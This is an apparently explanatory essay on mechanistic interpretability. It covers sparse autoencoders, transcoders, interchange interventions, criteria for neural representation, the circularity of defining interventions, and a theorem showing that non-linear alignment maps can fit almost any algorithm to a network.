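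In the more efficient version, an imaginary gambler makes a series of bets against each candidate value of the true average, choosing each bet after seeing the earlier results. If the candidate is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the initial stake by 20. The experimenter can therefore discard every candidate against which the gambler has reached that multiple, and keep the rest as the interval.

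Asiaee tested simplified versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits. The versions kept between 64 and 256 of the 512 units in one layer. When each retained unit had a 0.5 chance of being swapped, the best version agreed with the original network 69% of the time, and none could be certified at 90% agreement. With a swap chance of 0.1, the same version agreed 99% of the time, and certifying 90% agreement took 64 trials, compared with 1,141 using a simpler type of confidence sequence.

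The measure of disagreement also affected fidelity. In a separate test with a swap chance of 0.5, fidelity was 0.67 when Asiaee compared only the predicted digits and 0.58 when the score also used their probabilities. The intervals for the two values didn't overlap.

Asiaee also certified sets of attention heads in GPT-2 on the "John and Mary" sentences. Restoring 13 heads to their activations from an undamaged prompt recovered 97% of the model's preference for the correct name, and restoring three recovered 96%. The certificates account for sampling error for the stated inputs, interventions and score. They don't show that the score captures the right causal structure, and an average can be certified even when there are rare, severe failures.

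### Sparse autoencoders as recodings

Sparse autoencoders are the lossy recodings that interpretability researchers use most. The encoder turns an activation vector x into features f, and the decoder adds up one direction per active feature to produce a reconstruction x̂. Training penalises the difference between x and x̂ and, in many versions, also penalises active features.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) compares eight sparse autoencoders trained on the same 768-dimensional layer of GPT-2. The smallest had 768 features and a mean squared error of 2.72. The largest had 128 times as many features (98,304) and an error of 1.14, a reduction of 58%. All eight had between 35 and 44 features active at a time.

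They also measured how much of GPT-2's ability to predict text remains when the reconstruction replaces the layer, on a scale where 0 is performance with the layer ablated and 1 is performance with the original activations. The score depends on which kind of ablation is used as the baseline. The smallest autoencoder scored 0.915 against zero ablation but 0.876 against mean ablation.

The reconstruction error matters for interventions because two activation vectors can have the same features but different errors, so the features alone don't determine the state. A common remedy is to compute the error ε = x − x̂ before the edit and add it back afterwards. This is another selection rule, because the experimenter chooses the state with the old error from all the states with the edited features. But if part of a concept lies in the error, the edit leaves that part unchanged.

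An experimenter can also choose feature values that the encoder would never produce. For example, suppose a layer has two units and three feature directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder takes the dot product of the state with each direction and keeps only the largest result.

1. For the state (3, 4), the products are 3, 4 and 5. The features are (0, 0, 5), which decode to exactly (3, 4).
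2. The experimenter sets the first feature to 3. The features (3, 0, 5) decode to (6, 4).
3. Encoding (6, 4) gives products of 6, 4 and 6.8, so the features are now (0, 0, 6.8).

The experimenter set the first feature to 3, but the encoder outputs 0 for it. After a hard intervention, a variable should have the value that the experimenter gave it. Here the feature has that value only in the edited list, which the later layers never receive. They receive the state (6, 4), which the encoder maps to a stronger third feature.

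### Features that split and merge

Dictionary size can also affect what a feature represents. Larger autoencoders often split a broad feature into several narrow ones. Leask and colleagues cite a base64 feature (base64 is a way of writing data as text) that split into features for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters.

To test whether larger autoencoders only divide the same information more finely, they added features from a 1,536-feature autoencoder to a 768-feature one, one at a time. Features whose directions resembled an existing feature tended to make the reconstruction worse, because the combined autoencoder then represented the same information twice. The 657 features below the similarity threshold, including one for the phrase "make sure", tended to improve the reconstruction, so the smaller autoencoder had missed some information.

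Larger autoencoders can also merge features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes separately. A small autoencoder can use six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger one can use nine, one for each combination, with only one active at a time. Although the larger set contains no new information, the sparsity penalty favours it. The two sets allow different interventions. Switching off "blue" in the first leaves the square, but switching off "blue square" in the second removes both the colour and the shape.

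Leask and colleagues found signs of such merging by training a second autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions of the first. It reconstructed each direction from about four of its 2,304 features and explained 55% of the variance. For example, a feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included science, famous people and Germany. Given descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right original feature from five options 73% of the time. These experiments measure reconstruction and interpretability, but don't test whether editing the parts has the effects their descriptions suggest.

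Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested interventions in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. They generated over 380,000 sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Most features predicted only one concept, but predicting a concept as well as possible generally took about ten.

They then steered the feature that correlated best with each concept by setting it to five times its highest value in training and adding the reconstruction error back. They used probes on the final layer to measure the change in every concept. Selectivity was the change in the intended concept divided by the sum of the changes in all the others. It averaged between 0.25 and 0.84, depending on the autoencoder and model, so the side effects together were larger than the intended effect. Each one may have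 been smaller than the intended effect, since the sum covers many concepts.

Each feature had side effects of its own, which did not seem to come from interference between features, since steering two at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects (R² values of 0.98 or higher). The large setting may have contributed, since it lies far outside the range that the encoder produced in training. Steering one feature out of about ten also edits only part of a block.

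Block-sparse featurizers are meant to learn the whole block. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) describes a simple version that projects activations onto many small groups of directions, keeps the few groups with the longest projections, and sets the others to zero. The coordinates within a chosen group can vary freely, so one group could represent a whole colour circle.

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel and colleagues, 2026) built three variants for vision models and measured how many bits each needed to describe the activations. All three were more compact than autoencoders with single directions, and the concepts they found typically had two to four dimensions. Groups are therefore more plausible targets for intervention than single features, but compactness doesn't guarantee selective edits. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026), a follow-up that uses labelled objects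 to guide the groups, likewise warns that accurate reconstruction doesn't explain how the components organise concepts.

### Replacing a mechanism

A transcoder replaces a network component's computation, rather than recoding a state as a sparse autoencoder does. It takes the component's input and predicts the component's output through sparse features. Researchers can trace the computation through those features, but the transcoder may compute the same outputs in a different way than the component does.

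Suppose a component computes the absolute value of x by adding ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. The data contain only the inputs −2, 1 and 3. A replacement that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−2x − 2) gives the correct outputs on these inputs: 2, 1 and 3. Its second feature is active only for the input −2.

Slightly changing the input shows the difference between the original and the replacement. Moving the input from −2 to −3 raises the original's output from 2 to 3 but the replacement's from 2 to 4. Moving it from −2 to −1 lowers the original's output to 1 and the replacement's to 0. Comparing slopes at −2 also shows the difference without using inputs outside the data, since the original's slope there is −1 and the replacement's is −2.

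*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Anthropic, 2025) also uses absolute values. If one data point appears often enough in training, a transcoder can devote a feature to that point instead of learning the general rule. Penalising differences in slope as well as in output pushes the transcoder back towards the original mechanism.

Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) replaces components of language models with transcoders, whose features read from one layer and can contribute to the outputs of several later ones. The largest replacement for a small research model predicted the same next word as the original about half the time. To study a particular prompt, the researchers add the remaining errors back and keep the attention patterns fixed, so the replacement reproduces the original's output exactly. Because this agreement is guaranteed by construction, it is not evidence that the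 mechanisms match.

Only perturbations can show whether the replacement preserves the effects of interventions. The researchers changed features inside the original model and compared the results with the replacement's predictions. The predictions matched the results reasonably well soon after the edited layer, but the discrepancies grew as the change passed through later layers.

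## What a recoded variable must keep in order to mean the same

The equations of an exact transformation relate numbers to numbers, whatever the numbers stand for. Geiger, Harding and Icard stipulate that in their matching circuit A1 and A2 stand for the shapes of two objects, and A3 and A4 for the expressions on two faces. B2 then seems to mean "the two faces have the same expression". If the inputs stood for the colours of four cars, every equation would stay the same, but B2 would mean something else.

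After recoding a network, a researcher therefore needs to show more than matching outcomes to keep calling a variable "same expression". The rule linking values to concepts must change along with the values. The variable must carry information about the expressions, the network must use that information, and it must be possible for the variable's value to be wrong. The experimenter's physical intervention on the network must also count as changing that variable and nothing else.

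### Updating the link between values and concepts

In the hand-built matching network, the two units that encode B1 have activations (0, 0) for a match and (1, 0) or (0, 1) otherwise, so equal activations mean "match". The recoding u = h1 + h2, v = h2 turns these three pairs into (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The correct rule is now "match when u is 0". A researcher who kept the old rule would read (1, 1) as a match, although it encodes a mismatch.

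Some experiments can't reveal that a rule for reading a variable's values is outdated. Suppose a recoding flips both B variables, so that E1 = 1 − B1 and E2 = 1 − B2, and 1 now means "differ" instead of "match". The output mechanism is still C = XNOR(E1, E2), because flipping both inputs of XNOR leaves its result unchanged. A researcher who still reads 1 as "match" can run any number of interchange interventions without noticing the mistake, because copying E1 from one run to another has the same effect as copying B1 and doesn't require the researcher to interpret the copied value.

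Setting E1 to a chosen value exposes the mistake. When all four inputs are 0, both pairs match and the output is 1. The researcher, believing that 1 means "match", sets E1 to 1 and expects no change, but the output falls to 0. Perfect interchange-intervention accuracy can thus show where a network stores a two-valued concept without showing what each value means.

### Information, use and error

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) gives three criteria for saying that part of a system represents a property during a task. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform the task, and it must be possible for the part to misrepresent the property.

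B2 meets all three. In normal runs, its value always matches whether the expressions are the same, and C needs that value to give the right answer. An experimenter can make B2 wrong by showing the network two smiling faces and setting B2 to 0. B2 then stands for "different expressions", which is false, and the network gives the wrong answer.

In the redescribed circuit, where D1 and D2 replace B1 and B2, D2 fails the information criterion. D2 is 1 when the two comparisons agree, so if the inputs are random bits, it is 1 half the time whether or not the faces match. On its own it carries no information about the faces, even though the output always equals it. D1 fails the use criterion, because it always has the right value for the shapes but changing it never changes the output.

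A researcher can easily violate the misrepresentation criterion without noticing. Suppose a researcher labels a feature "dog", finds it active on a picture of a wolf, and relabels it "dog or wolf". If the researcher does this after every unexpected activation, the feature can never be wrong, because its label is just a list of whatever activates it. Renaming a recoded variable after each failed test creates the same problem.

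Geiger, Harding and Icard allow that the D circuit may still represent whether the shapes match. In a trained network, a region of a layer's state space may carry the meaning instead of a unit. For the D circuit, they go further and look to the operation that transports "set B1 to 1". When A1 and A2 are both 1, this operation changes nothing, so in that sense the circuit already represents the shapes as matching. The operation for "set B1 to 0" changes the output as expected. By this standard, all three criteria hold again.

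This standard seems generous, because the operations can be arbitrarily complicated. It makes triviality arguments possible, on which almost any network would count as carrying out almost any algorithm.

### Four senses of "representation" in neuroscience

Neuroscientists also use "representation" in several senses. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) distinguish four in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*. They write s for the feature of interest, n for other features and r for the neural response. Entropy, H, measures how much a quantity varies, and mutual information, I, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

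| Dimension | Question | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | How well can one infer the feature from the response? | I(s; r) / H(s) |
| Specificity | How much of the response's variation does the feature explain? | I(s; r) / H(r) |
| Invariance | With the feature fixed, is the response independent of other features? | 1 − I(n; r given s) / H(r given s) |
| Functionality | Do later processes use the response as information about the feature? | a causal question |

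In the running example, a person looks at apples and decides whether to eat them. Suppose the response consists of two independent bits, one for whether the apple is ripe and one for the colour of its packaging, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Sensitivity to ripeness is then 1, because a decoder can recover ripeness without error. Specificity is 0.5, and invariance to packaging is 0.

An invertible recoding of the whole two-bit response changes none of these three numbers, because it keeps every distinction between states. But it can change the numbers for a single coordinate. For example, replacing the first bit with the XOR of both bits lowers that coordinate's sensitivity to ripeness from 1 to 0. A claim that a group of neurons is sensitive to a feature can therefore remain true after a recoding that makes the same claim false of each coordinate.

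The measures also depend on which features the researcher includes. If all the red apples are ripe and all the green ones unripe, a response to colour looks perfectly sensitive to ripeness. Pohl and colleagues recommend using a variety that can be ripe while still green. Once colour and ripeness vary independently, a response to colour no longer carries information about ripeness.

Functionality corresponds to Harding's use criterion. A decoder could recover ripeness from a brain area that doesn't meet this criterion. For example, activity might spill over from the area that judges ripeness into a neighbouring area that has no part in the judgement, or another area might only monitor what the person decided. Neither area contributes to the decision by representing ripeness.

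The four dimensions allow for misrepresentation, although it isn't one of them. Someone who knows little about trees may often mistake other species for beeches. The response's sensitivity to species is then well below 1, but it may still be more sensitive to species than to any other feature. So errors alone don't show that a response is about something else.

In *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, Richmond doubts that anyone needs to define representation to understand how neuroscientists use it. Engineers call the voltages in a circuit 1s and 0s because this lets them plan the wiring with logic. Historians of science say that a pin-and-slot device in the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek astronomical calculator, represents an irregularity in the Moon's motion. This lets them use what they know about the Moon as a model of the device. Richmond thinks that people who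 talk of representation are projecting the structure of one domain onto another, and that they can do this whether or not the device "really" represents the Moon.

Researchers would then not have to prove a further fact about what a recoded variable means. But the projected model still has to match the causes inside the system. A researcher who called D1 "same shape" and expected changing it to affect the output would be wrong on Richmond's account too.

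### Why the natural reading of "intervention" is circular

The remaining condition concerns the experimenter's action. In the dialogue by Jørgensen and colleagues, Sofia predicts that if Omar intervenes to set B to 5, A will keep its old distribution. There are two obvious ways to read the "if" part:

- Omar does anything at all that fixes B at 5. The prediction can then fail even if A does cause B, because Omar may have disturbed A as well.
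- Omar does something that fixes B at 5 and leaves the distribution of A unchanged. The prediction then holds even if B causes A, because the "if" part already contains the result.

Neither reading tests which variable is the cause. Yet the second follows naturally from the definition of an intervention, under which an intervention leaves all other mechanisms unchanged. Jørgensen and colleagues turn that definition into a rule for classifying actions. An action counts as a given intervention if the targets behave as intended, every other variable depends on its parents as before, and no new dependencies appear. But an action meets these conditions exactly when it produces the distribution the model predicts for the intervention, so this is the same circular rule as Sofia's.

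One might hope to find a better rule by listing what it should do. Jørgensen and colleagues consider four reasonable requirements:

- If an action produces exactly the distribution that the model gives for some intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- An action doesn't count as two interventions for which the model predicts different results.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions the researcher has listed.
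- An action that creates dependencies ruled out by the model's graph doesn't count as an intervention.

They prove that any rule meeting all four is the circular one, at least for actions that change something. To see why, suppose an action counts as intervention d.

1. Since the action counts as an intervention, it creates no forbidden dependencies. Some intervention e in the model, perhaps one that replaces every mechanism, must therefore give exactly the distribution that the action produced.
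2. The researcher adds e to the list. The action still counts as d, because the rest of the list makes no difference.
3. The action also counts as e, because it produces e's distribution.
4. An action can't count as two interventions with different predicted results, so the model predicts the same distribution for d as for e. Its prediction for d was therefore bound to be correct.

### Rules that let a model fail

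To escape the circle, a researcher has to give up at least one requirement. Jørgensen and colleagues work through in detail three rules that do this.

One approach allows only perfect interventions, which cut a variable off from all its causes. In its example, LDL and HDL are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and the average heart-disease score is 2·LDL − HDL. A researcher who measures only total cholesterol finds that the score rises by half a point for each point of total cholesterol, and proposes that total cholesterol causes the disease. A treatment then raises average LDL by 1, which also raises the average total by 1. The researcher's model predicts that the average score will rise by 0.5, but it rises by 2.

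Under the circular rule, someone defending the model could say that the treatment also changed how heart disease depends on total cholesterol. The perfect-intervention rule does not allow this defense, because heart disease would still depend on total cholesterol under the supposed new mechanism. Researchers can therefore refute the model without knowing about LDL and HDL. But the rule can be too strict when an action fixes one variable completely and only alters how another responds to its causes. Researchers may then have to reject a model that describes both changes correctly.

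Another rule treats every action as an intervention on a single variable, even if several variables changed. Suppose two hidden units have values h = (3, 2), with u = h1 + h2, v = h2 and output u. Lowering h2 to 0 while h1 stays at 3 also sets v to 0, so under this rule it counts as "set v to 0". The (u, v) model then predicts an output of 5, because it leaves u unchanged, but the actual output is 3. Similarly, changing h to (5, 0) counts as "set h2 to 0". The (h1, h2) model predicts 3, because it leaves h1 unchanged, but the actual output is 5.

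If the experimenter may use both edits, both models fail under this rule, though both would pass under the circular rule. If every permitted edit changes only one of the two units, the (h1, h2) model passes and the (u, v) model fails.

The third rule accepts only the simplest way of carrying out an intervention. Jørgensen and colleagues imagine a study of what a week of smoking does to the heart. If the participants also began a hard exercise programme to offset the damage, the results wouldn't answer the question. The study can't ask them to change nothing except smoking, because smokers inevitably take breaks and carry lighters. But the rule does exclude the exercise programme, since smoking plus exercise is clearly not the simplest way to take up smoking.

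Much then depends on how one measures the simplicity of an action. Suppose someone can stand in one of six positions, with 1 to 3 on the left and 4 to 6 on the right. Positions 1, 3 and 5 bring a reward, and the others bring a penalty. A model with only the variables "side" and "reward" predicts that going left brings a reward two-thirds of the time. If the simplest action specifies the least, "go left" means choosing among the three left positions with equal probability, and the prediction is correct. If the simplest action takes the fewest steps, "go left" always means going to position 2, which is nearest, and the person never gets a reward.

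The measure of simplicity must be defined independently of the model. Counting the model variables that an action changes would bring back the circularity, because that count depends on the model being tested.

Experimenters in established fields often share habits that settle such questions without discussion. Jørgensen and colleagues doubt that this is true of research on language models. Developers might try to make a model more honest with human feedback or with another training procedure, and researchers have no common intuition about whether these count as the same intervention on honesty. A causal theory of the model's behaviour would have to specify which of the model's other attributes may change along with its honesty.

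### Grue variables

Even with a fixed rule for classifying actions, a researcher must choose the variables. Eberhardt's title *Green and grue causal variables* alludes to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An object is "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. "Bleen" swaps the colours. These definitions look artificial because they mention a date, but someone who started with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", so logic alone doesn't show which pair is basic.

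Eberhardt's translated variables have the same symmetry. The original variables, x1 and x2, are the positions of Spirtes's two particles. The translated variables are the mixtures y1 = 2·x1 + x2 and y2 = x1 + 2·x2, but one can just as well define x1 and x2 in terms of y1 and y2.

The linear models that Eberhardt studies have the form x = Bx + e, where the matrix B lists the direct effects and e contains the error terms. If y = Tx for an invertible matrix T, then y = (TBT⁻¹)y + Te, which is another linear model. Spirtes works through a case in which one variable causes the other:

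- The original equations are x1 = e1 and x2 = 3·x1 + e2, where e1 and e2 are independent and have variance 1.
- In the translated variables, they become y1 = 2·y1 − y2 + f1 and y2 = 4·y1 − 2·y2 + f2, with f1 = 2·e1 + e2 and f2 = e1 + 2·e2.
- Solving each equation for its own variable gives y1 = y2 − f1 and y2 = (4/3)·y1 + f2/3.

The single arrow from x1 to x2 has become a loop between y1 and y2, and the new error terms, f1 and f2, have a covariance of 4.

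An experiment can refute an incorrect model, such as one with 2 in place of the coefficient 3, but its result alone can't show which of the two correct descriptions to use, because both predict the same result, each in its own terms.

Checking whether the system settles down doesn't distinguish the original variables from the translated ones either. Eberhardt notes that the translated matrix has the same eigenvalues as the original, and these determine whether the effects die out. Eberhardt also grants, for the sake of argument, that the system settles after every intervention. If the variables remain undetermined under that assumption, an approach based on settling has no better chance with systems that don't settle. *Experimental Indistinguishability of Causal Structures* (Eberhardt, 2013) gives an example in which the causal structure remains undetermined after every possible experiment.

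x1 and x2 are the simpler choice here, since a single arrow with independent errors is simpler than a loop with correlated errors. But one choice isn't always simpler than the others. If the two positions are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, their sum and difference are independent too. Spirtes points out that linear models with normally distributed variables always allow infinitely many sets of variables that seem equally simple in this way.

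As v = h2 showed, a variable can keep its values but change its causal meaning. Spirtes gives an example with two symmetric descriptions of the same system, so there is no reason to prefer either. The system has two bits, both initially 0, and a variable S that is 0 when the bits are the same and 1 when they differ. If the description consists of S and the first bit, setting S to 1 while holding the first bit fixed gives (0, 1). If it consists of S and the second bit, setting S to 1 while holding the second bit fixed gives (1, 0).

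### Letting data, actions or purposes choose the variables

Data can sometimes reveal a bad variable. In *Variable Definition and Independent Components*, Casini, Moneta and Capasso (2021) imagine that HDL causes one disease and LDL another, but researchers record only total cholesterol and the two diseases. The diseases are independent, but become dependent given total cholesterol. Standard causal-discovery algorithms therefore get the direction wrong and identify both diseases as causes of high cholesterol.

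Casini and colleagues avoid the mistake by separating the data into independent sources of variation. A properly defined total would have some variation of its own. Here, everything that changes the total also changes one of the diseases, so the method flags the total as ill-defined. Separating the sources generally requires data that aren't normally distributed. A total may also be ill-defined when it is analyzed with some variables but not with others.

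Another approach builds variables from their relations to one another. *Unsupervised Discovery of El Nino Using Causal Feature Learning on Microlevel Climate Data* (Chalupka, Bischoff and colleagues, 2016) grouped detailed maps of wind and sea temperature over the equatorial Pacific according to how the two were related. The climate states El Niño and La Niña emerged as groups, although the method had no information about when they had occurred. Grouping the temperature maps alone did not reveal El Niño.

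Janzing and Garrido Mejia determine the causal direction from the available actions, as in their example of an urn of red and blue balls. If one can push each particle separately but can't coordinate the pushes, the natural variables are the positions. If the only available device changes one mixture and preserves the other, the natural variables are the mixtures.

The philosopher James Woodward starts from the purpose of causal knowledge. Accounts of this kind treat causal relations as ones that people could in principle use to control things, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* counts Woodward among those who restrict the choice of variables because interventions on some, such as total cholesterol, give misleading causal information.

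Woodward also uses proportionality, the idea that a cause should include the details that matter to the effect and leave out the rest. If a pigeon pecks at anything red, "red" is a better variable than "scarlet".

Starting from actions works well for medicine or physics, where the world limits what anyone can do. Artificial networks impose almost no such limits, so someone has to choose which actions to allow, usually for a purpose such as changing the sentiment of a sentence without changing its topic. For networks, starting from actions is therefore largely the same as starting from a purpose. The experimenter still has to find out whether any edit achieves that purpose.

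### Writing the meaning into the test

Interpretability researchers have begun to state such purposes as part of the test. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) point out that interchange-intervention accuracy depends only on the high-level model's answers, not on its variables or mechanisms. Researchers still usually write a complete algorithm just to produce those answers.

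Muratore and Mathis replace the algorithm with a "semantic program" that has two parts. An outcome library lists the possible answers for each prompt, one per value of the variable. A transport rule specifies how the answer should change after a swap.

In one example, a prompt asks what colour coconuts are and offers four colours, labelled X, C, P and A. The correct answer, brown, is second. The variable is the position of the correct option, and the library is the list of labels in order. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.70 to C and 0.05 to each other label. The probabilities of the four labels add up to 0.85, and dividing each by that total gives a reading of (0.06, 0.82, 0.06, 0.06) over the four positions.

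The source is another question, with the labels K, B, Q and D, whose fourth option is correct. After the swap, the model should choose the coconut question's fourth label, A. This distinguishes position from label, because if the swapped part of the state carried the label of the source's correct option instead of its position, it would push the model towards D, which isn't one of the coconut question's labels.

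A transport rule can also specify when an intervention should not change the answer. For questions about places, swapping the part of the state that encodes a place's continent should change the answer to "which continent?" but not to "which language?". The researcher thus specifies some of what the swap should leave unchanged before seeing the result.

The method then learns a small subspace to swap, much as distributed alignment search does, but uses the transport rule instead of a high-level model's predictions. It pairs prompts at random and takes the target readings from the unmodified model, so nobody has to supply correct answers. Muratore and Mathis found that it performed about as well on an established benchmark as supervised alignment with the same amount of data and training. On science questions, its subspace tracked the model's own answers, including wrong ones, better than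 a subspace trained on the correct answers. A version also trained for control produced the requested answer in 94.8% of new cases, without a source prompt.

Training the subspace on the model's own answers helps meet Harding's third criterion, which concerns misrepresentation. If the model wrongly believes that the third option is correct, the subspace should carry "third", which we can identify as a misrepresentation by comparing it with the correct answer. A subspace trained on correct answers would have to carry a value that the model isn't using.

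A semantic program still fixes a variable's meaning only through its effect on answers. A subspace could pass the multiple-choice test whether it holds the position of the option that best fits the question or a later decision about which position to choose, because both lead to the same answer after every swap in the test. To tell them apart, a researcher would need a task in which the best-fitting position and the chosen position differ, such as a prompt that asks for a wrong answer.

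## Why unrestricted recodings can fit any algorithm

Philosophers worried about overly permissive mappings decades before interpretability researchers did. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) objected to the idea that a physical system runs a program whenever some mapping matches its states to the program's states, because almost any system would then run almost any program. Geiger, Harding and Icard return to these "triviality arguments" because researchers studying neural networks have produced a stronger one.

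### Rocks, programs and causal structure

Putnam's kind of argument works for any system whose state keeps changing. Suppose a rock passes through four different microscopic states, r1 to r4, while a program alternates between states A and B. If A corresponds to "r1 or r3" and B to "r2 or r4", the rock goes through A, B, A, B, just as the program does. Grouping the states differently would match the rock to a different program.

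David Chalmers replied in the 1990s that the mapping must preserve causal structure. A program determines what would happen from every possible state, whereas the mapping for the rock covers only the four states that occurred. He also treated a program's state as a list of components. Each component must correspond to its own part of the physical system, and the parts must affect one another as the components do.

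Constructive abstraction has similar requirements. But researchers usually recode a layer with an invertible function, called an alignment map, before looking for the blocks, and the definition allows any invertible function. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that Chalmers's causal requirement excludes very little without further limits on this function.

### The theorem's five assumptions

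The theorem concerns any algorithm and any network that meet five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Texts and digital images meet this condition.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. For every layer and every possible answer, some activation vector makes the network score that answer strictly above all others. No input has to produce this vector.
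4. The algorithm fits inside the network. Each of its variables can have a unit of its own, in an order that respects the order of computation, with at least one unit left over in every layer.
5. The network gives the correct answer to the task on every input, as the algorithm does.

Under these assumptions, some alignment map makes the network and the algorithm agree on every interchange intervention, including those whose source run itself contains a swap. The theorem doesn't cover setting a coordinate to an arbitrary number.

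The researchers prove that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random weights meet the second assumption with probability 1. They also ran 1.28 million inputs through a small trained network and found no two with the same hidden state. The third assumption can fail in language models because a narrow final layer may prevent some words from ever getting the highest score, but this seems rare in practice.

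The fifth assumption limits "any algorithm" to algorithms for the task the network solves. A network that adds can't be matched to an algorithm that multiplies. When nobody intervenes, the alignment map and its inverse cancel out, so the map can't correct a wrong answer. Under the theorem, every such algorithm fits the network equally well if the network is large enough.

### How the proof builds the map

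Suppose a network's input is a circle or a square, coloured red or blue, and its output is the name of the shape. The hidden unit h1 is 1 for a circle and 0 for a square, and h2 is 1 for red and 0 for blue. The network outputs "circle" when h1 is above 0.5, so colour has no effect on the output.

A strange algorithm for the same task stores the object's colour in a variable, V. It names the correct shape if V matches the object's colour and the wrong shape otherwise. In ordinary runs V always matches, so the algorithm is always right, but replacing V with the other colour should reverse the answer. Swapping h2 in the network does not have this effect.

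The construction in the proof nevertheless finds V in this network:

1. Give each hidden state a code in which every coordinate identifies the whole state. Let the blue square be (1, 1), the blue circle (2, 2), the red square (3, 3) and the red circle (4, 4). The first coordinate is the block for V, with 1 and 2 meaning blue and 3 and 4 meaning red.
2. Swap the first coordinate between two runs. With the blue square as the base and the red square as the source, this gives (3, 1), a code that no input produces. Since the code identifies both inputs, it determines the algorithm's answer, "circle".
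3. Decode each mixed code to a hidden state that no input produces and from which the network gives the required answer.

| Base | Source for V | Mixed code | Algorithm's answer | Hidden state chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | Red square | (3, 1) | circle | (0.9, 0.2) |
| Blue square | Blue circle | (2, 1) | square | (0.1, 0.2) |
| Red circle | Blue circle | (2, 4) | square | (0.2, 0.7) |

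Each of the 12 mixed codes can have its own hidden state, so the map is invertible. Interchange-intervention accuracy is then 100%, even though the network ignores colour.

The general proof repeats this layer by layer. Because the set of inputs is countable, there are enough real numbers to give every hidden state its own value in each coordinate. No layer loses information, so the codes still determine all the algorithm's variables. The third assumption guarantees one hidden state for each answer, and the network's continuity guarantees infinitely many more nearby, so there is always an unused state for each mixed code.

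The map defeats Chalmers's reply because it meets the causal requirement. V has its own coordinate, and every swap has the effect that the algorithm predicts. Geiger, Harding and Icard add that the corresponding operations on the network form an intervention algebra, so an experimenter can change one variable without disturbing the others. Unlike the mapping for the rock, which covered only what did happen, this map also covers what would happen after each swap, because its inverse works like a table of the required answers.

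### Training flexible maps

Proving that a map exists doesn't mean anyone can find it, so the researchers returned to hierarchical equality, the task of deciding whether (w = x) = (y = z), with a three-layer network that was over 99% accurate. They compared using no map, a rotation, and a reversible neural network with ten layers, which can learn complicated non-linear functions. For each option, they used 1.28 million interventions for training and 10,000 others for testing.

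Accuracy for the two equalities fell sharply in the third layer when the map was a rotation, as in the original study of distributed alignment search, but it was almost perfect in every layer when the map was non-linear. The earlier conclusion that these variables are easier to find in early layers therefore depended on the choice of map.

The non-linear map still scored about 50% for the identity of the first object, which is chance. It could not get above 55% even on its training data. But when the researchers gave it only 1,000 training examples, it scored over 99% on them. They concluded that the map guaranteed by the theorem was too complicated for a reversible network of this size to learn.

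They also fitted maps to equality networks at different stages of training. With the most flexible map, accuracy was over 80% even when the network's weights were random. As training went on, simpler maps gradually reached high accuracy too.

The language experiments used the "John and Mary" task, in which the model must name the person who receives something. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. The researchers tested Pythia models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, swapping half the coordinates of a middle layer. Only the two larger models learn the task in training, but a non-linear map reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy in randomly initialised models of all four sizes.

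For the largest model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage of training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. Maps with one or two layers became perfect later in training. Rotations came close to perfect only when the model was fully trained. Of five separately trained versions of this model, one never learned the task, and the researchers could not find an alignment in another, perhaps because they had not tuned the map's training.

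These results are explained by the scoring method, not the theorem, because random networks violate the theorem's fifth assumption. In the equality experiments, every training and test run included a swap. After a swap, the map can produce a hidden state that happens to give the desired answer, even if the network's answers to ordinary inputs are random. The algorithm is not an abstraction of such a network under the full definition, which also covers runs without interventions. Including unmodified runs in the score would reveal the failure.

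### Several algorithms for one network

The theorem implies that a network has no unique explanation if every alignment map is allowed. According to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues had already shown in 2025 that several algorithms can fit the same network, and that one algorithm can fit several parts of it. Sun and Toneva likewise note that two models can have more than one alignment map between them.

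Some of this is harmless. In the equality task, a model with variables for both equalities and a model with a variable for only the first can both be right, because one leaves out a detail of the other.

The researchers also tested two genuinely different algorithms for the same task. The task is to compute (a and c) or (c and b), which is the same as c and (a or b), where a, b and c each state that two objects are equal. One algorithm stores "a and c" and "c and b", while the other stores "c" and "a or b". Neither pair of variables determines the other. For example, if "a and c" and "c and b" are both false, c could be true or false.

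The researchers trained one network to store the first pair in its second layer and another to store the second pair, so they knew which algorithm was correct for each. With rotations, accuracy in the first network was perfect for the correct algorithm and about 75% for the incorrect one. In the second network, the incorrect algorithm scored about 65%. With the non-linear map, these differences almost disappeared, so the test no longer showed which algorithm a network had been trained to use.

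### Allowing only linear maps

Most interpretability research already assumes that alignment maps are linear. Geiger, Harding and Icard defend this assumption by arguing, as neuroscientists do, that if a simple linear decoder can recover some information, later parts of the system can probably read it easily too. They also point out that linear maps have located variables in many tasks, and that as of 2025 no known causal variable in a pretrained large language model needed a non-linear map.

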